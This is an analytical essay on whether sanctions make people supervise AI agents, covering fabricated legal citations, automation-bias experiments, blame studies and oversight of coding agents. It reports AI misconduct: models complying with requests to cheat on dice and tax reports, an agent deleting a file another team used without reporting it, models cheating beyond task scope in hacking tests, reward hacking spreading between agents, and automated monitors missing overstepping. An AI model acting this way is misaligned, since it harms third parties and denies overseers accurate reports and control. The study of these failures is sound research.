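*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put Charlotin's count at 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026. Nearly 60% of them date from 2026. Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 as of early October. Law360 Canada reported that Canadian decisions flagging fictitious cases rose from 7 in 2024 to 80 in 2025. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October.

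But the worldwide figures have recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. If the 19% drop between the first and third quarters holds, it would be a clear change from the growth of 2025.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. About 59% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose.

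### Why the cases multiplied

The number of recorded cases is the product of three quantities:

cases = A × e × c,

where A is the number of filings written with AI, e is the share of those that still contain an invented citation when filed, and c is the share of faulty filings that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are supposed to reduce e by making lawyers check. They could succeed while the number of cases rose, if A or c grew fast enough. For example, if AI-assisted filings increased from 10,000 to 100,000 and recorded cases from 100 to 500, cases per filing would have halved.

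AI use in court filings has grown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints and flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The share of federal civil cases brought by self-represented people has also grown, from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% afterwards, according to *The New Pro Se* (2026).

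Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fakes, having learned from *Mata* what to look for. Software can help. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that caught 84% of the errors planted in legal documents. Its combined accuracy score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so someone still has to open the cases. Invented citations are easier to prove than most careless work. Burton reports in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* that Charlotin believes sloppy lawyers would once have got away with such work.

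The AI tools did not improve steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Early models invented about 25% of their citations, the best model of 2024 invented 1.2%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.6%. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one fake about 12% of the time with the 2024 model and 49% of the time with GPT-5.1.

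These rates let us estimate when a $3,000 penalty would make checking worthwhile for a lawyer. Suppose checking ten citations takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, or $600 in total. If courts catch every fake, the expected penalty for an unchecked GPT-5.1 document is 0.49 × $3,000 = $1,470. Checking therefore pays if courts catch more than about 41% of faulty documents. With the 2024 model, the expected penalty is only about $350, so checking does not pay even if courts catch everything. If a sanction also cost the lawyer $50,000 in lost business, checking the 2024 model's work would pay if courts caught more than about one faulty document in ten. But it is unclear how much business sanctioned lawyers lose. Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", though some still win their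 cases.

Small penalties and low odds of being caught could therefore explain why a calculating lawyer would not check, but many of these lawyers do not seem to have calculated at all. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases (Melendez, 2026, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who filed a corrected brief that contained more fakes. A lawyer already caught by a court should expect close attention, so low odds of detection do not explain these cases well.

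Lawyers could reasonably plead ignorance in 2023. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that publicity about *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive. By 2026 a judge quoted by AFP had said that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", while fining a lawyer $1,000 and ordering him to take a three-hour course. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that his filing contained invented quotations, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the corrected version still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

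Busy people who know that AI invents cases evidently do not always check the ones it cites. This may be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The firm in Brinsa's example had done much of what a supervision rule would require, but nobody opened the cited decisions before the filing went out.

### Cases per AI-assisted filing

The most useful missing figure is the number of cases per AI-assisted filing by lawyers. Nobody seems to have estimated it, and Vaquill AI points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. As a rough comparison, Shah and Levy's measure of AI use rose 18-fold between 2023 and 2026, while American cases involving lawyers rose about 90-fold. That would mean roughly five times as many cases per AI-assisted filing, when deterrence should have lowered that rate.

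This estimate is very fragile. It starts from only four cases in 2023, and Charlotin did not begin the database until April 2025, so he may have missed earlier cases. The measure of AI use covers complaints, including those by people without lawyers, whereas many invented citations appear in briefs filed later in a case. AI detectors are also unreliable on legal text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also raises concerns about false alarms, especially for non-native English speakers.

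Even an accurate figure would not quite settle the question, because cases per AI-assisted filing equals e × c. If courts caught twice the share of fakes while lawyers filed half as many, the figure would not change. Researchers could measure e directly by checking every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings. They could then compare courts that had recently imposed a heavy sanction with similar courts that had not. They would need older filings as a baseline, since Liu and colleagues' agent also found citation errors in briefs written before modern AI.

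Charlotin attributes the recent fall in cases mainly to better AI tools, but heavier sanctions are another possible explanation. The two are hard to separate because *Couvrette* and *Lnu* came at about the same time as the improvement in tools. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help, since both groups benefit from better tools but only lawyers risk suspension. If cases fell equally fast in both groups, better tools would be the more likely cause. If they fell much faster among lawyers, deterrence would be more plausible, although lawyers may also have switched to better tools sooner.

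Subtler errors could also replace the obvious ones. A real case that does not support the lawyer's claim is harder to catch than an invented one. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists avoids the most embarrassing sanction but may still mislead the court.

### Bans on authors and programmers

Scientific archives and software projects have begun to punish unchecked AI work with bans. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references. Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, warns contributors that it will ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submits poor AI-generated work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, made a similar threat to people who send worthless security reports. In January 2026 they also stopped paying rewards for security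 reports, which removed much of the reason to send worthless ones.

A ban needs no lawsuit and puts very little burden on the project. It is much weaker against a programmer who can open a new account than against a scientist who publishes under a real name because, as Friedman and Resnick argued, people who can easily replace a pseudonym can escape a bad reputation. Like the scientist, a lawyer cannot easily come back under another name.

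Science has the kind of measurement that the courts lack. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction. Invented references were especially common among small teams and authors early in their careers, who still have reputations to build. Repeating the audit on papers submitted after the new bans would show whether authors had started to check their references, if it accounted for improvements in the AI tools.

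## Experiments on accountability and checking

The lawyers who cited invented cases could have lost their licences, but nobody can observe how carefully they would have checked without that threat. Experiments can get around this problem. Researchers give people a task and an automated assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, tell a randomly chosen group that they will have to answer for their work, and compare how many mistakes each group catches.

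### Simulated cockpits

Psychologists ran early versions of these experiments in the 1990s, as aircraft cockpits became more automated. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

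The aid gave no warning on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error, and automation bias can cause both.

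These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still failed to look at the gauges. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is apparently not enough to make them check it. But the aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar simulation to test whether accountability reduces errors. They told each group of students that they would have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, or how well they tracked the target. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for response times or tracking did not. The heating firm's office manager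 answers for the cost of parts, not for the accuracy of the purchasing agent's emails, so that accountability may not lead anyone to look for false quotes.

Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies did double-check the automation more, but this does not show that feeling accountable causes checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. The experimenter's instructions may have added little because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives every day.

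The other evidence is thin. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. With only about 13 students in each group, this result may be partly due to chance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that reminding users of a hiring tool that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of a single score did. Perhaps people prepare when they expect to justify their decisions, but pay little attention to a general reminder that they are responsible.

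The cockpit experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Checking a competitor's quote may take a phone call, which is much slower than the second it takes to read a gauge. Wilkins noted in a thesis at Arizona State University that there was little research on accountability in work with machines. There still seems to be very little on AI agents.

### Answering for results or for method

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (procedural accountability). In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks which kind produces better judgements. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability experiments, most of which did not involve machines, favoured procedural accountability. It concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to an informed audience whose views they do not know.

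Outcomes are a poor guide to how carefully someone supervises a good agent. Suppose the purchasing agent invents a quote in 1% of orders and the heating firm places 40 orders a month. An office manager who never checks anything has a 67% chance of a month without a false quote. If outsiders discover only one false quote in ten, the chance of a month without a discovery is 96%. A proprietor who judges the manager by complaints will therefore rarely be able to tell careful checking from none, but would be able to tell within a day by asking to see the competitor's quote behind each email.

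Reputational sanctions mostly depend on outcomes, because customers do not see how a firm supervises its agents. Procedure also matters under FINRA's rules and in negligence claims. But procedural accountability has a weakness too, since the manager could save every quote without reading any. Outcome accountability worked in the 2000 cockpit study, but the experimenters there could see every mistake, unlike the heating firm's customers.

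### Paying people to be right

Some recent experiments vary financial incentives instead of accountability. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They deliberately chose questions that their AI system would get wrong. Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

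The table gives the results for participants who had AI advice, first without and then with money at stake. The number of participants includes those who had no access to advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Requests for advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 812 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 5.4 → 4.9 |
| Reminder before every question | 843 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 5.3 → 4.5 |
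| Reminders, with advice shown automatically | 853 | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | – |

Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful but did not undo the effect of the advice. In the first two of these experiments, people without AI answered 28% of questions correctly even with nothing at stake. With AI and reminders of the stakes, participants would have lost about six cents a question on average, while they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

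Overconfidence may explain why the money had so little effect. In the first experiment in the table, access to AI raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake. A penalty makes checking more valuable in Huang and colleagues' verification model, but someone who feels sure of an answer does not expect to find an error.

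These experiments measured whether people relied on the advice, not whether they checked it against another source. The advice was also almost always wrong, and a business would soon stop using an agent that bad. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite similar results from Shaw and Nave, whose experiments varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

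Making people more suspicious of AI advice would not necessarily improve their decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. Participants who saw one display rejected 44% of the wrong advice and followed 68% of the correct advice, while those who saw another rejected 35% and followed 77%. The second, more trusting group responded appropriately more often, in about 67% of trials compared with 62%. To do good, a sanction therefore has to make owners look for evidence, since making them distrust everything their agents produce could lead to more mistakes.

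### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People in the experiments above wanted the machine to be right. An owner may instead gain from an agent's misconduct, as the heating firm did from the false quote. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this temptation in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

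In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% among people who told the program exactly what to report for each number, about 50% among those who chose example data to train it, and about 15% among those who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were very similar among those who did.

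Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because they counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Misreporting is also the only way to make more money from a die roll, whereas a purchasing agent can save money honestly by finding a cheaper pump. The office manager's savings target is therefore not evidence that anyone at the heating firm wanted the agent to lie.

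In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between human and AI agents. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. About half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

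The difference was smaller in a version where agents declared income subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of the human agents and 61% of the AI agents did so. In each group, 35% declared everything, and most of the remaining human agents declared only part of the income. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

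The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty and fairness was much less effective with the three newer models. Owners can easily add a specific ban, but only for kinds of misconduct they have thought of.

A sanction that required proof of an explicit order would be easy to avoid. An owner could set an ambitious target, leave the method to the agent and truthfully say that nobody had asked it to lie. An owner who did this with human employees would risk some of them refusing or reporting the request. An agent that complies removes much of that risk, although its logs may preserve more evidence than a conversation would. This loophole is a reason to base sanctions on what the agent did, as vicarious liability does, or on whether the owner took obvious precautions such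 as banning false quotes.

Owners could also get dishonest work without giving any suspicious instructions. In a supplementary study, participants chose among agents after seeing what each had reported in the past. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A heating firm that bought the purchasing agent with the largest past savings might end up with one that lies.

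Cheating carried no penalty in any of these experiments, so they show how people behave when only conscience restrains them. Many might set the dial differently if they faced a real risk of losing customers.

### Whom observers blame

Vague instructions may also protect an owner's reputation. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, the user's average fell to 50, and the AI's was 74. The user's average fell no further when the AI had also chosen the goal.

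Together with the dice experiments, this result is discouraging, because the instructions that invite the most cheating also seem to attract less blame. But asking an AI to make money is innocent in itself, so participants had good reason to blame that user less. They might blame a user more if the user expected the AI to break the law or ignored earlier warnings. Adding the AI's developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause of the harm, but did not change how they saw the AI.

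An AI cannot legally bear fault, so jurors who blame one must assign its share to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in two cases each, such as one about an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants about the legal rule and asked them to divide the fault again.

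One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In reassigning the AI's 15%, the participant cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's share. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, someone who had lost $100,000 would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the victim would get nothing either way.

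In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user, though this includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. In 27%, the victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would give them, and the company received less. Victims received more than their proportional share in only 13 of the 389 answers analyzed, so the problem looks real but uncommon.

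How a shift in blame affects an owner depends on the owner's role. Air Canada deployed the chatbot on its website, so it would have benefited if blame had shifted to the customer. The heating firm bought its agent from a vendor, and its role is closer to the user's in this study. If blame shifted from the vendor to the heating firm, the sanction on the agent's owner would be stronger.

Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. The studies described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but did not make clear which member had caused it. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member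 was an AI than when it was a person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less freedom to decide for itself.

These findings are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, whereas the bank's customers would not know who had made the mistake. The comparisons also differ, since Carro and Lagnado compare a user to an AI in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare someone who works with an AI to someone who works with another person. The second comparison matters more to a business deciding whether to replace an employee with an agent, and it suggests that the agent would not be a reliable scapegoat.

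Participants can assign blame for free, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) they had to pay to punish. The 633 American participants judged people who had kept £4 for themselves instead of taking £2.40 and leaving £1.60 for a charity. Participants could give up some of their own money to take three times as much from the selfish person.

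On average, participants took about 65p from people who had acted without advice and 52p from people whose adviser had recommended the selfish choice. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, even though participants considered people more responsible for following an AI's selfish advice than a human's. This difference between judgments and punishment is a reason to be cautious about the other studies, which measured only opinions. An owner who blames an AI's recommendation may be punished somewhat less, but probably no less than one who blames a consultant.

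Reputational sanctions do not require blame. Even if the supplier blames only the agent for the false quote, it still has reason to distrust the heating firm's emails as long as the firm uses the agent.

### From the laboratory to a business

Participants in the film experiments could lose at most 60 cents, and cheating on all ten die rolls gained only 25 cents. Larger stakes might make people check more, but perhaps not always, since some lawyers risked suspension by not checking. The cockpit simulation lasted just over an hour, while an owner may use the same agent for years and become either better at spotting its errors or bored with looking for them. Participants also had no customers who would remember a lie.

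Few of the experiments involved real AI agents, and those that did asked them only to report dice rolls or income. None gave an agent access to a company's email, where a mistake could affect strangers and the owner might never learn of it.

Experiments on individuals may also underestimate what sanctions can do. A person in a laboratory can only try harder or ignore the machine, but the heating firm could buy a better agent, limit what it can send or pay someone to check its work. But a firm could also hold an employee responsible without giving them the time or authority to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that this creates only an illusion of human control.

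A company that sells purchasing agents could run a more realistic test. It could recruit a few hundred businesses that agreed to occasional audits, and plant false quotes in the draft emails that their agents asked them to approve. The company would block those emails before they reached a supplier. A random half of the businesses would have a public rating that fell whenever they approved a false quote. After six months, the company could compare how many false quotes each group approved, and count how many businesses opened a new account to escape a bad rating.

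## How people supervise agents in practice

The best records of how people supervise agents come from coding agents, which write and change software. Developers adopted agents early, and the companies that make coding agents can log each time a user approves an action or steps in. But software is unusually easy to check, because a developer can run a program to see whether it works. The heating firm's office manager can't test an email to a supplier that way, so supervision in other trades may be worse than these records suggest.

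### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

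Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are catching misconduct. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users were also unusual. The data covered only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

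Complex tasks received less supervision than simple ones. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Still, an owner worried about sanctions would want to supervise complex tasks more closely than simple ones, unless the complex tasks were less risky.

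Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer, so the purchasing agent's false quote would also count as irreversible.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

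A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are tired, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. While the testers used the agent for a coding task, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

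The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they could not lose their own data or upset customers. People who risked a sanction might have done better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about blocking attacks by outsiders.

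Many users had already stopped reviewing their agents' actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work they were doing may explain some of this gap.

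In an earlier test, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A sanction that leads an owner to demand more approvals may therefore achieve very little. Fewer, better-chosen requests might work better. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections were presumably matters of taste, but people evidently read the plans. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check in only at key milestones.

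### What developers check

Logs record when somebody clicked "approve" but not what they looked at first. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, each for about an hour. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, who are at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They mostly reviewed the results, and they used several shortcuts:

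- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could read everything an agent produces. But the shortcuts are poorly suited to catching some kinds of misconduct. The purchasing agent might plan to ask three suppliers for quotes and negotiate with the cheapest. An office manager who approved the plan and then saw a lower price would have no reason to suspect that the agent had lied.

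Developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code for larger systems because colleagues in meetings would rely on the developer to know exactly how it worked. This small reputational incentive seems to have produced close supervision, though the evidence is only one person's account.

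Effort alone may not be enough to catch defects in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

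In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents that operate a computer much as a person would. The participants worked on live websites using four oversight strategies, which differed in how much they delegated to the agent and how closely they kept the person involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but those strategies gave people no comparable advantage in correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Planning seems to work mainly by preventing problems, which is useful to an owner who doesn't expect to be watching when something goes wrong.

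### Whether supervision erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, its supervisor gets less practice at the task and knows less about what is going on. The supervisor then struggles to intervene in the rare cases that need it. For example, an office manager who has not priced a pump in two years may not notice that a rival's supposed offer is implausibly low.

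The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves human operators with the hardest interventions and little practice for them. Much of the newer research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also about subjects other than agents, including studies of overreliance on AI advice and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot. This research makes skill loss plausible, though the essay writers were not supervising anything.

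The evidence about agents themselves is thinner. It consists largely of programmers' own accounts of boredom and interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. Passi also co-wrote the argument. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 developers worried about losing their understanding of their own code, but nobody tested whether they had lost it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence that attention fades within a session. It doesn't show a loss of skill, because the testers might have been as alert as ever the next morning.

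Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine user only judges a result, while an agent's supervisor must authorise actions within a long plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt. Researchers could test this by asking developers to find planted errors without AI help, before and after a year of heavy agent use, and comparing their results with those of developers who used agents less.

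If the argument is right, a sanction may come too late to help. An owner who wants to remain able to supervise the agent has to pay for practice now, such as a week each quarter in which the office manager buys parts without it. The practice helps only if the agent misbehaves later, so a firm under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to skip it.

### Choosing a better model

Owners can also reduce an agent's misconduct without monitoring it, by choosing one built on a model that misbehaves less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, lets owners compare 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file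 store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives four of the results. The last column is a calculation of how much of each model's cheating a supervisor would have to catch for that model to match the best model running with no supervision.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Share a supervisor would have to catch |
|---|---|---|
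| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible improvement in human attention would make up for the worst of these models. Sanctions are also most likely to work on decisions like choosing a model, which an owner makes occasionally and deliberately, perhaps after reading about a competitor's embarrassment, rather than many times a day.

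The differences between models may be smaller in other settings. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured cheating in tests of hacking ability, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. The narrow range doesn't contradict Gray Swan's wide one, because all four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks that training methods substantially affect how much a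 model cheats. If so, developers could change their training when owners start to avoid models that cheat.

Neither set of tests measures quite what the supplier cares about. An agent that tampers with a test deceives the person it works for, who then has good reason to want a different model. But the purchasing agent's lie to the supplier saved its owner money, and participants in the dice experiments preferred dishonest agents. A sanction is therefore more necessary for misconduct that benefits the owner, and the firm would need a ranking that measures it.

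The firm might not be able to choose a model, because its vendor picks the model and could replace it overnight. Even a developer at a large company may not make the choice. One in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study thought that another team had probably picked the model. Owners who rely on a vendor can switch vendors or ask for a particular model in the contract. Nobody seems to have studied whether owners switch models after a sanction, though vendors' sales records could show it.

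A well-behaved model may also behave worse when working with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An owner whose agents share a record of their work would therefore need to remove a cheat from the record as well as reject it. The scores of individual models would not reveal this problem.

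### Limits, logs and doing without

Like FINRA, Willison favours denying agents access to data or tools that could cause harm. Some restriction is already common. In Anthropic's February study, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Isolating a coding agent from the rest of a computer is safe, but somebody has to adjust the settings each time the agent needs to do something new, and a busy owner may remove the limits instead.

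The log of a long task can contain more than a person can follow. AI monitors could point out which decisions a person should review. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on this, partly with real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Given only the earlier part of the session, even the best monitors scored only about half marks for identifying the decision the user had objected to. Organising the evidence for the monitors usually helped, but only a little on this task. A log is still useful after a complaint, when the owner knows what to look for.

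An owner can also respond to sanctions by not using an agent, or by not using one for a particular job. Usage data can't show how often this happens, because an owner who gives up an agent disappears from the data. If sanctions drove away the most careful owners, average supervision would look worse even though nobody had become less careful.

### Putting one employee in charge

Some firms make one employee answerable for each agent and often call that person its "owner". Here the word refers to the employee, not the firm that deploys the agent and bears the sanction. The arrangement is meant to make the threat of a sanction against the firm a reason for that employee to pay attention.

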